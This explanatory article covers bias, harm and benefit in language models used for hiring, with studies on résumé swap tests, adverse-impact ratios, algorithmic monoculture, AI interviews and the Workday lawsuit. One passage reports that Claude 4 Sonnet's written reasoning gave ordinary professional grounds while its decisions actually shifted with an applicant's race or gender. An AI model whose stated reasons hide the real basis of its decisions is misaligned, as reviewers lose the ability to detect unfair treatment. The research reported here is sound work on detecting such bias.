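# Biases, harms and large-scale benefits of language models in use

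## What counts as bias, harm and benefit in a deployed language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Developers make one by training a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numerical connections, on an enormous quantity of writing. The model can then summarise a report, answer a question or sort a pile of documents, although nobody programmed it specifically for those tasks. Employers now use language models to go through job applications, hospitals use them to draft and condense notes, and public bodies use them to search archives. Many people also talk to them when they are unhappy. Researchers have found bias and harm in such uses, and large benefits in some of them.

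### How bias gets in

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model is made in stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and its connections come to reflect the patterns in them. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. They then connect it to other components, such as a chat window, web search and filters. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with an interface and other tools. A deployed system is broader still, covering the model in real use together with its instructions, its data, the people who act on its output and the rules they work under.

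The training text is the most obvious source of bias. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, report that the usual methods of collecting and filtering text over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. Developers may discard as much as 90% of the raw text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a rule about what counts as good writing also determines whose writing the model learns from.

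Human feedback further narrows the range of voices, because the raters are often few or similar to one another. Peking University used 28 internal annotators to build a widely used set of safety preferences. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, drew more than 13,000 contributors in 35 languages, but 89.1% of them identified as male and their median age was 26. A model trained to please such raters will tend to adopt their idea of what makes an answer polite, professional or risky.

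Bias can also depend on the instructions a model receives. Most products place a hidden text, the system prompt, ahead of anything the user types. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bias depends on where information about the user appears. The study used 50 group labels and six commercial models, with the label in the system prompt, in the user's message, or nowhere. In one experiment the models described social groups, and the researchers scored how favourable the wording was. In another the models ranked groups in 40 scenarios about sharing out resources. All six models showed more bias in their descriptions when the label was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, and the gap was wider in larger models. In the ranking task, too, information in the system prompt could push results further from the baseline than the same information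 in the user's message. The models have since been superseded, but products still layer instructions in this way. A company that builds on another firm's model sees only its own instructions, and the user normally sees none.

Finally, bias can come from the setting in which a model is used. A summary of a case file also lacks whatever the caseworker left out. Staff may also accept a model's output without checking it, a habit known as automation bias, and they may check more carefully for some people than for others.

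### Bias, harm and two meanings of unfairness

Researchers use the word "bias" loosely. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from ten years of work on the subject and found that 155 gave no working definition beyond a technical measure. They also found that 151 papers studied gender and only 57 studied race or ethnicity. Ghosh and Wilson separate bias, a lean in one direction, from harm, damage to somebody. The distinction is useful because a model that leans towards American spelling is biased in the plain sense but hurts hardly anyone. The bias that matters for fairness is a systematic difference in output that correlates with a person's group and that the task does not justify. Even this bias becomes a harm only when someone bears a loss.

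Three kinds of harm recur in the literature:

- Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly denies a person or group a job, money, care or another good. A letting agent's software ranks an applicant lower because of her surname, and the flat goes to someone else.
- Representational harm occurs when a system's output stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group. A parent asks for bedtime stories about a hospital, and in every one the surgeon is a man and the nurse a woman.
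- Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. A bank's chat assistant keeps misreading a customer who writes in a regional dialect, and he has to rephrase each question. *Back to the Communities*, a 2025 evaluation of image generators, counts this extra labour as part of the harm.

One kind of harm can turn into another. As Ziems and colleagues point out, a model that serves some workers badly may lower their wages once their jobs depend on it. They also note that researchers have many tests for stereotypes but have historically lacked standard tests for allocative harm, even though it harms people most directly.

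All of these can involve different treatment, unequal results, or both. Different treatment means that two people who are alike in every relevant respect get different answers because of their group. Unequal results means that groups fare differently overall, whatever the reason. An employer's model that marks down every applicant with a gap in employment applies the same rule to everyone, but it will reject more women if more women have taken time out to raise children. Conversely, a model that favours women for some posts and men for others treats individuals differently in every case, but may pass women and men at the same overall rate. Lawyers call a much lower pass rate for one group adverse impact, whatever the intent, and often begin assessing it by dividing one group's pass rate by another's.

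Statisticians have turned these ideas into formal measures. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who deserve a favourable decision, each group gets it equally often. Equalised odds also requires this among people who do not deserve one. These measures can conflict, and Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between racial groups, and its maker replied that the same scores were equally accurate for each group. Selbst and colleagues argue that mathematics cannot settle which measure should count, because the choice depends on what an error does to people in that setting.

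### Why the model alone is the wrong unit

Selbst and colleagues argue more broadly that fairness belongs to institutions such as courts and workplaces, and that a tool is only one part of them. Engineers usually describe a program by its inputs and outputs alone, which works well for testing accuracy but leaves out the rest of the institution. On their view, fairness should therefore be assessed for the whole socio-technical system, a working arrangement of people, institutions and technology whose results depend on all three.

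A risk tool for bail decisions may come with a guarantee that its recommendations differ little by race. Release rates can still differ, because judges make the final decision and follow such recommendations unevenly. If two groups of 100 defendants pose the same risk, the tool might recommend release for 80 in each. If the judge follows every recommendation in one group but detains 20 of the 80 recommended for release in the other, the release rates are 80% and 60%.

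The reverse also occurs. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) recounts research on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that helps American child-protection staff decide which reports to investigate. The tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased, but workers reduced the bias by overriding it. By contrast, in *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, staff with access to a risk score showed smaller racial gaps in their investigations of low-risk children than staff without it. Neither tool is a language model, but whenever a person decides how to use a model's output, testing the model alone does not show even the direction in which the final outcome will be biased.

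Selbst and colleagues call the neglect of such people the framing trap, and describe four related mistakes. The portability trap is assuming that a tool that is fair in one place will be fair in another. The formalism trap is treating one mathematical measure as the whole meaning of fairness, which in law also depends on procedure. Dismissing a worker because of race is illegal, while dismissing the same worker for another reason may be lawful, although the outcome is identical. The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes how people around it behave, as when judges come to rely on a score or give more weight to whatever it measures. The solutionism trap is overlooking the possibility that the best answer involves no new technology.

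Dhole, in *Large Language Models as SocioTechnical Systems* (2023), applied the list to language models, for which portability is a selling point. In one of his examples, from the first weeks of ChatGPT, the system was asked whether Taiwan is part of China. It replied in Chinese that the two were inseparable, and in English that the matter was controversial. The language of the question had brought out different parts of the training text. Nobody had chosen that difference, and an evaluation only in English would have missed it.

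This critique can go too far. Nobody can model a whole court or hospital, and Selbst and colleagues concede that trying to include everything would lose the benefits of abstraction. They suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) adds that tests without context give narrow insight but can still find patterns that would be unacceptable in any setting. For example, developers can fix a model that insults one religion on request without first running a field trial.

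### What three kinds of study can show

A swap test changes only a name or group label in an input and measures how the output changes, a comparison researchers can easily repeat thousands of times. Since everything else stays fixed, a consistent difference must come from the label, so these tests provide the clearest available evidence that a model treats individuals differently. For example, researchers using JobFair, a collection of résumé templates that Ziems and colleagues describe, vary the demographic details and have models score and rank the résumés.

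The résumé test is much weaker evidence about what happens to people. The résumés are artificial, the prompt may not resemble any employer's, and no recruiter acts on the ranking. Findings can also depend on how researchers alter the text. The test's design also prevents it from detecting some unfairness. For example, a model that penalises every career gap equally would pass a swap of male and female names. Bengio and colleagues describe a more general "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release fails to predict usefulness or risk in practice. This gap affects claims of benefit and harm equally.

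Records of real use, such as logs, decisions, case files and complaints, show what happened to actual people, including things no one had thought to test. They usually lack a comparison. If an employer rejects more older applicants after adopting a model, the model may be responsible, or the mix of applicants may have changed. Records also have systematic gaps. For example, an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Collections of incidents are even harder to interpret. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) mentions public repositories that had indexed more than a thousand AI failures by mid-2025. A reader cannot turn such a count into a rate without knowing how many uses went well.

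In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which people, offices or cases get the system and which carry on without it. This makes the two groups alike on average, so any later difference in results is, within the limits of chance, the effect of the system as people used it. That effect includes how a judge responds to a score, for example, as well as the score itself. If the group without the system works unaided, the trial also provides a human baseline, which is how well and how fairly people do the task without the model.

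Trials have limits of their own, and the most serious is that they can miss rare harms. If a system badly injures one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 2,000 people has about a four in five chance of including no such case. An average gain can also hide a loss to a small group, unless the trial is large enough to examine that group separately. A result from one hospital may not hold at another, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the result is published. Researchers also cannot ethically assign people to a system they expect to hurt them, which is one reason trials tend to start from a hoped-for benefit.

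### The vocabulary of audits

An audit is a systematic check of records, decisions or a system against a stated standard. Auditors examine language models and can also use them to search document collections too large for staff to read. Four numbers help describe how well such a search finds items with a given property. Precision is the share of flagged items that have the property. Recall is the share of items with the property that the search flags. The false-positive rate is the share of items without the property that the search flags. The base rate is the share of all items in the collection that have the property.

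The base rate matters more than most people expect. Suppose a model searches 100,000 documents for a forbidden clause, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with the clause | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 9,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,950 | 4,500 |
| Precision | 15% | 67% |

The model performs identically in both columns, but when the clause is rare, more than five flags in six are wrong. A reviewer who acted on them without reading the flagged text would do considerable damage. Readers can therefore learn little from a published recall figure unless they also know the base rate and who checks the flags.

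The harm from a wrong flag depends on the task. Selbst and colleagues contrast résumé screening with criminal justice. If a résumé screen passes an unsuitable applicant, the employer only has to hold an extra interview, but a suitable applicant it rejects has no further chance. In a bail hearing, a false alarm about risk keeps someone in jail.

### From lists of harms to a comparison with benefits

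The early attempts to map this field were lists of risks. The best known is *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), mostly researchers at DeepMind, who finished it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. They set out 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like conversation, and wider effects on jobs, access and the environment. They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", a sensible precaution when few people had used such models. They left out risks that depend on a specific application and said they had not weighed benefits.

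Later reviews could draw on more experience of models in use. Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, identified 14 categories of risk and harm in 167 papers and sorted them by whether they affect individuals, society or the living environment. Chen and colleagues reviewed 200 studies and arranged harms by stage of development and use, starting with the treatment of data workers before release. Their last category, which the 2021 list had set aside, is harm in downstream applications, such as high-stakes decisions and schooling. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for assigning responsibility, uses a similar order and argues that harms accumulate from stage to stage, so that a flaw in the data can lead to a wrong clinical decision. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, but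 Bengio and colleagues dropped it from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability.

The newer schemes are better at locating harms, but they don't cover benefits. A benefit is a gain to someone compared with what would have happened without the system, such as an hour saved, an illness caught, or a record read that nobody would otherwise have opened. Like a harm, it has to be judged against a baseline, and the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed.

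Findings of harm often come from controlled prompts, while findings of benefit often come from field trials and other studies of people at work. Neumann and colleagues measured shifts in a ranking. Some of the productivity studies that Bengio and colleagues cite found that software developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster. A change in ranking can't be converted directly into time saved. To compare them, someone has to trace how each affects people and then decide how much weight to give each effect. Judging any given use therefore requires knowing whether the whole arrangement leaves people better or worse off than the human practice it replaces, who those people are, and whether anyone has measured the harm and the benefit in comparable terms.

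## Screening job applicants

Researchers had a good baseline for human bias in hiring before language models existed. Since the early 2000s, economists have sent employers fictitious résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and counted the replies. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) found that White-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of about two percentage points, again in favour of White-sounding names. Employers who adopt AI are therefore replacing or adding to a practice with known biases.

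Many employers use AI to screen applicants because they receive so many applications. American companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article by researchers who studied one large vendor. A language model can help an applicant write a résumé, score that résumé for the employer, hold a first interview, or recommend whom to see. The evidence differs considerably between these uses.

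### Swap tests disagree about who gains

A swap test on résumés repeats the economists' experiment with a model in place of the employer. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), at the University of Washington, ran an early and widely reported one. They took more than 500 public résumés from nine occupations and gave them names typical of Black or White men or women. They then matched the résumés to job descriptions using three embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that a program can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the models favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons and female-associated names in only 11%. Résumés with Black men's names did worst, and the models never favoured them, according to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening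 tools are very prejudiced, study finds*.

Those percentages measure how often a group came out ahead, not by how much. They also come from a ranking by textual similarity, in which no model judged the applicants. When researchers asked conversational models for a score or a decision, the results were often the opposite. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models score about 361,000 randomised résumés. Women received higher scores and Black men lower ones, with gaps of one or two per cent.

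Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that the direction of bias depends on a model's age. They ran 24,024 paired job postings through each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest OpenAI model they discuss, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later with complete gender data favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points or showed no clear gap. On race, newer models with a significant gap favoured Black-coded names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The gender and race biases tended to go together, and the only model that favoured White-coded names also favoured male-coded ones. One plausible explanation is that developers trained later models against the older prejudice and overshot, but a swap test can't establish the cause.

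The bias an audit finds also depends on which question it asks. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as better qualified. But they recommended paying her less, in some models about 89 cents for each dollar offered to him. An audit that looked only at hiring would have reported a bias against men and missed the bias against women in pay. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) concludes more generally that when studies use different candidates and measure different outputs, their results may disagree because the models differ or only because the measurements do.

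### Realistic prompts bring the bias back

Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was an easy remedy for bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still works when the prompt includes an employer's actual instructions. They took résumés from the information technology category of an existing collection, varied the names, and asked commercial and open models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias. The warnings worked when the prompt left out the employer's instructions, and the open models then showed gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points.

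Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached about 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the inclusive language on Meta's page was the cause, but the gap persisted when they removed it.

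Small changes in the instructions affected the racial gap in ways that were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering eliminated the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

Reading the model's reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks identified 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the demographic signal changed. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender and gave ordinary professional grounds for each decision, so a recruiter checking the explanations one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

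Removing names does not fully solve the problem either. When the researchers anonymised the résumés and added membership of an alumni network, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. College can also signal other things, such as prestige, but a correction aimed specifically at race shrank the gap.

That correction works inside the model. As a network processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long vector, or list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these vectors over texts about White people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* that tracks race. They then computed the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction, and moved every new vector *v* to it:

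v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The edited vector is equally close to both groups' averages along *u*, and its components at right angles to *u* are unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender. The gaps usually fell below one point and always below 2.5. Scores on a standard exam of models' general ability dropped by less than half a point for two models and by 3.7 points for the worst affected. An employer can make these edits only with access to a model's internal workings, which customers of closed commercial models don't have.

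Even these prompts simplified real recruitment. They typically lacked a detailed job description, and they compared only Black with White applicants and men with women. The experiment is strong evidence that a finding of no bias on a simple test does not carry over to more realistic conditions, but weaker evidence about the size or direction of bias at any employer.

### An average of zero, with gaps in both directions

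*Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, helps to reconcile some of the findings on gender. As Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes, the researchers first had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the candidate's gender assigned at random. Models then scored the applications and suggested salaries. This design separates bias in how a model describes a candidate from bias in how a model judges one.

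Gender differences appeared in both the wording and the scoring. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the gender specified in the prompt from the wording with 81% accuracy. The average gap in scores between men and women was close to zero across all occupations, but there were gaps within occupations, with women scoring lower than men in some jobs that men dominate and higher in some that women dominate. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) had found a similar pattern, with models recommending men more often for construction and women more often for personal care.

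SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) collects expert comments on the study. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, puts the scoring gap at about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. The average gap in recommended pay was 1.6%, or about 79 dollars a month on a salary of 5,000, far below the real pay gap. But hiring uses cut-offs, so a small difference in score can decide whether a candidate advances. In occupations where women are fewer than 10% of workers, a female candidate's chance of passing the first screen was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's.

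Instructions also failed to correct the gap here. Asking the models to be neutral changed little, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the size of the original gap. Giving the models more detail about education and experience reduced some of the differences in how they wrote résumés, but some differences in how they assessed them remained.

Carrasco Farré thinks the opposing gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another, because a test weighted towards engineering and one weighted towards nursing would show opposite biases. This can explain only some of the contradictions. Karvonen and Marks used résumés from information technology, a field with more men than women, and found a preference for women. Gao and colleagues gave different models the same task and found biases in different directions, which the mix of occupations doesn't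 explain either. The model, prompt, occupation and question all seem to matter, and an employer can't infer its own system's bias from a study's average result. Bias in either direction is a legal problem in the United States, where anti-discrimination law protects White and male applicants too.

### How a model can form a new stereotype

All these tests look for prejudices that a model acquired in training. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago tested whether models would form new prejudices. They had 15 models play a hiring game from an earlier experiment with people. The player assigns candidates to jobs and learns after each choice whether the hire succeeded. The candidates belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and every candidate is equally likely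 to succeed in every job.

People playing the game tend to form stereotypes anyway, and the models formed stronger ones. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, divided the groups between jobs most sharply. Within a model family, newer and larger models with better reasoning produced more biased results.

The bias comes from a lack of exploration. Suppose every candidate has a 70% chance of success and the first Tufa hired as a doctor fails. A player who wants the best result next time will try another group. If an Aima succeeds, it seems sensible to keep hiring Aima doctors. The player then collects more and more evidence about the Aima but knows nothing about the Tufa beyond that single failure. Early bad luck goes uncorrected because the hiring stops, whereas early good luck tends to be corrected as the player keeps hiring from that group and sees its real success rate. To avoid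 this, the player must occasionally take an apparently worse option in order to learn, and the models did so too rarely. Greater ability made the problem worse because more capable models draw sharper conclusions from the first few results.

The game differs from most screening, in which a model scores each résumé separately and receives no data on how anyone performed. It is closer to a system that keeps a record of past placements, or one that an employer regularly updates with data on its successful hires. Such an employer has the same problem as the player, since it sees only the performance of the people it hired. Removing old stereotypes from a model's training text would not protect against this problem.

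### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Swap tests detect different treatment. To find unequal results among real applicants, American regulators start with the impact ratio, which is a group's pass rate at a selection step divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If 30% of older applicants pass and 50% of younger ones do, the ratio for older applicants is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

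The gap must also be too large to put down to chance. The usual check divides the difference between the two pass rates by the variation one would expect if the groups really had the same chance:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the pass rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the pass rate of both groups together. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant. If 60 of 100 White applicants and 36 of 100 Black applicants pass, z is 3.4 and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With the same rates but ten applicants in each group, z would be about 1.1, which is not significant.

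Failing the rule can prompt an investigation and serve as evidence in court, but it does not by itself make a practice illegal, because the employer may be able to justify the practice. In the United States, a 2025 executive order also called into question the idea of liability for unequal results.

### What 4.2 million applications showed

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each position, pymetrics trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes, to tell at least 50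 of the employer's current staff from random people in pymetrics's own database. The classifiers were not language models, and no program read résumés. Each applicant got a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier recommended those who scored 0.5 or more. On average, it turned down 41.8% of applications. Since a position drew about 2,400 applications, the researchers assume that a person was unlikely to look at the ones it turned down.

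Taken together, the results pass the four-fifths rule. The classifiers recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 52.5% of those from Black applicants (0.90 of the White rate) and 53.3% of those from Asian applicants (0.91). Researchers from pymetrics had already published much the same finding.

Bommasani and colleagues then did the calculation separately for each position, as the guidelines do for an employer's jobs. They included positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and adjusted for the number of tests because a few of the hundreds of positions would look unfair by chance. Of the positions they could test, 10.62% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% of positions and 14.74% of applications. If the classifiers for those positions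 had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants.

Pooling results across positions can hide unequal treatment in one of them. Suppose four positions each attract 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants, and the screening treats the two groups alike for three positions but not for the fourth.

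| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 1 to 3, each | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Position 4 | 600 of 1,000 | 360 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| All four pooled | 2,400 of 4,000 | 2,160 of 4,000 | 0.90 |

The pooled ratio matches the one in the pymetrics data, even though a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to a position that fails the rule badly. This happens because the fair positions dilute the unfair one. Pooling can also cancel opposite gaps, as in Stanford HAI's example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance. Dilution probably matters more in the real data, since White applicants faced adverse impact in only 0.5% of positions. An applicant rejected for a finance job gains nothing when someone else gets a warehouse job. Whether a good overall result can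 legally excuse a biased step is a separate question.

About 62% of applicants did not state a race in one of the four groups that the researchers compared. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the problem as a result, because many positions had too few applicants known to belong to those groups to test. They also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it, so the disparities arose despite a precaution that many vendors may not take.

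### Rejection by every employer

The same records made it possible to test whether some applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to, which no single employer could check. This may happen if many employers buy screening software from one vendor and it marks an applicant down. Bommasani and colleagues call this outcome systemic rejection, and they call the shared dependence that might cause it algorithmic monoculture.

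Some applicants would be rejected everywhere by chance. If each employer decided independently, the probability of being rejected by all of them would be the product of their rejection rates. At the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected for all four, but 10% were. For people who applied to ten positions, the same rough calculation predicts that about one in 6,000 would be rejected for all ten, but 4% were. The researchers used each position's own rejection rate instead of the average, and found more systemic rejection than chance predicts at every number of applications.

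This happened partly because 42 of the models were used by more than one employer, so an applicant could apply to two employers and get the same score from the same program, although few people did. More often, the models were different but used results from the same games. The company stored an applicant's results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year.

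Correlated rejection is not necessarily unfair, however. Weak candidates should fail more often than strong ones wherever they apply, even if every employer judges independently and well. Bommasani and colleagues answer this partly by looking at the 83,000 applications of Kline, Rose and Walters, where rejections across firms matched what would be expected by chance. This comparison is limited because the economists designed their fictitious résumés to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make independent employers agree. The pymetrics data include no measure of quality, so they cannot show how many of the people rejected everywhere deserved a better result.

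A simulation gives firmer evidence that these applicants could have passed elsewhere. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants from a random sample through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. The harm therefore depends on how widely people apply. When the simulated applicants chose among positions that attracted similar people, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below one in 1,000. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. Most real applicants in the data applied only once.

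### What carries over to language models

The arithmetic of pooling applies to any selection step, but the percentages do not carry over to résumé screening by language models, because résumés and games contain different information and language models work differently from small classifiers. The Bocconi result is the same phenomenon in language models, with gender instead of race and occupations instead of positions.

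The same pattern appeared in a third kind of system. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a public employment agency in Barcelona whose staff search a commercial candidate database and draw up shortlists by hand. Across about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings, men and women did equally well overall. In jobs with mid-range salaries, however, women's impact ratio for reaching the shortlist was 0.786, just under the threshold, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. There were no candidates aged 55 and over, though this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An impact ratio for the shortlist would not reveal their absence, because a group with no candidates has no pass rate. The agency couldn't say how far the software was responsible, because the vendor had not disclosed how the software matched and ranked people.

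Monoculture may matter more with language models than it did at pymetrics. Different vendors can build their screening products on the same few models, so employers who choose different products may be relying on the same model. But Karvonen and Marks found that a language model's answer can change with the prompt, so two employers who give it different instructions may get different verdicts on the same person. Nobody has yet published records from language-model screening on the scale of the pymetrics data, so it is unknown which effect is larger.

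Regulators have been slow to address pooling. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's sample calculation appears to merge data from different positions and employers. Compliance is also low. Galdón-Clavell cites research finding that only 5% of the employers covered had posted an audit and that 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios, though employers with bad results had an obvious reason not to publish. The European Union's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk, but legislators agreed in May 2026 to delay the resulting duties until December 2027.

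### AI interviews and a measured benefit

The best evidence of benefit in hiring comes from a different step, the interview. Brian Jabarian of the University of Chicago and Luca Henkel of Erasmus University Rotterdam report a randomised trial of interviews by an AI voice agent in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes it as a study of 70,000 job applicants. The applicants were seeking customer-service jobs in the Philippines through a recruitment firm. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned them to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the AI agent, or a choice between the two. In every case a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standard test, and decided whether to make an offer.

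The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, a rise from about 8.7% of applicants to 9.7%, although professional recruiters had predicted that they would do worse. Job starts rose by 18%, and the number of applicants still in the job a month later rose by 17%. Because these two increases were almost the same, the extra hires seem to have been about as likely to stay as the others, and not simply weaker applicants whom the recruiters had let in. Transcripts suggest that the AI interviews did better because they drew out more information relevant to the job.

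Applicants did not seem to mind being interviewed by an AI. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI, and people with lower test scores were more likely to pick it. Applicants interviewed by the AI and those interviewed by a person were similarly satisfied. In a survey, about 3% of people interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with about 6% of those interviewed by a person. But about 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and about 7% had technical problems.

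Unlike a swap test, the trial followed real applicants into real jobs and compared the AI with the human practice it replaced. But its result applies only to a process in which the AI asks the questions and people make every decision. Reports of discrimination measure what applicants perceived, so they will not reveal a biased score that nobody sees. If vacancies were limited, some of the extra offers may have reduced the offers made to applicants in the other groups.

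The trial provides almost no evidence about race. The applicants were in one country and applied for one type of work, and the comparison does not correspond to the Black and White groups in the American studies. For example, the trial does not show whether the voice agent would understand every accent equally well. If it understood some accents less well, that quality-of-service harm could lead to lost jobs in a more mixed labour market. Finding out would require a similar trial with enough applicants from each group to compare their job offers.

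### Whether recruiters correct the machine

Employers often cite human review as the safeguard, and in the interview trial people still made the decisions. Another University of Washington team tested how well such review protects against biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations. The researchers matched the résumés for quality and used names and affiliations to indicate whether each candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations from what they believed was an AI system, whose racial preferences the researchers had set in advance.

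People who worked alone, or with unbiased recommendations, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations were biased, up to 90% of the time they chose candidates from the group the system favoured, whichever group that was. Some followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious links, in this case between race and status. This made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes.

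The participants were not recruiters with a job to fill, and the researchers deliberately made the candidates hard to tell apart, which gives a recommendation more influence than it would have over a clear-cut choice. But a first screen often involves similarly close choices. A reviewer also sees one vacancy at a time, so a bias that is obvious across 1,000 decisions may be invisible in any one of them. Given Karvonen and Marks's finding, the model's stated reasons would not reveal the bias either.

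### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in California is now considering who is legally responsible for such a system. Workday sells software that employers use to manage applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company there in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer had rejected him.

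Workday replied that it is not an employer and that its customers make the decisions. In 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated some rejections to its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Workday must face the suit.

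By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against any of them. The parties are now disputing whom the software scored. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined, and that the plaintiffs have obtained no applicant data from its customers. In 2025 it told the court that it could identify an applicant's score from one of its tools if the customer consented. Neither side can calculate an impact ratio until someone produces those scores for each position, along with the applicants' ages.

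## Advising clinicians and patients

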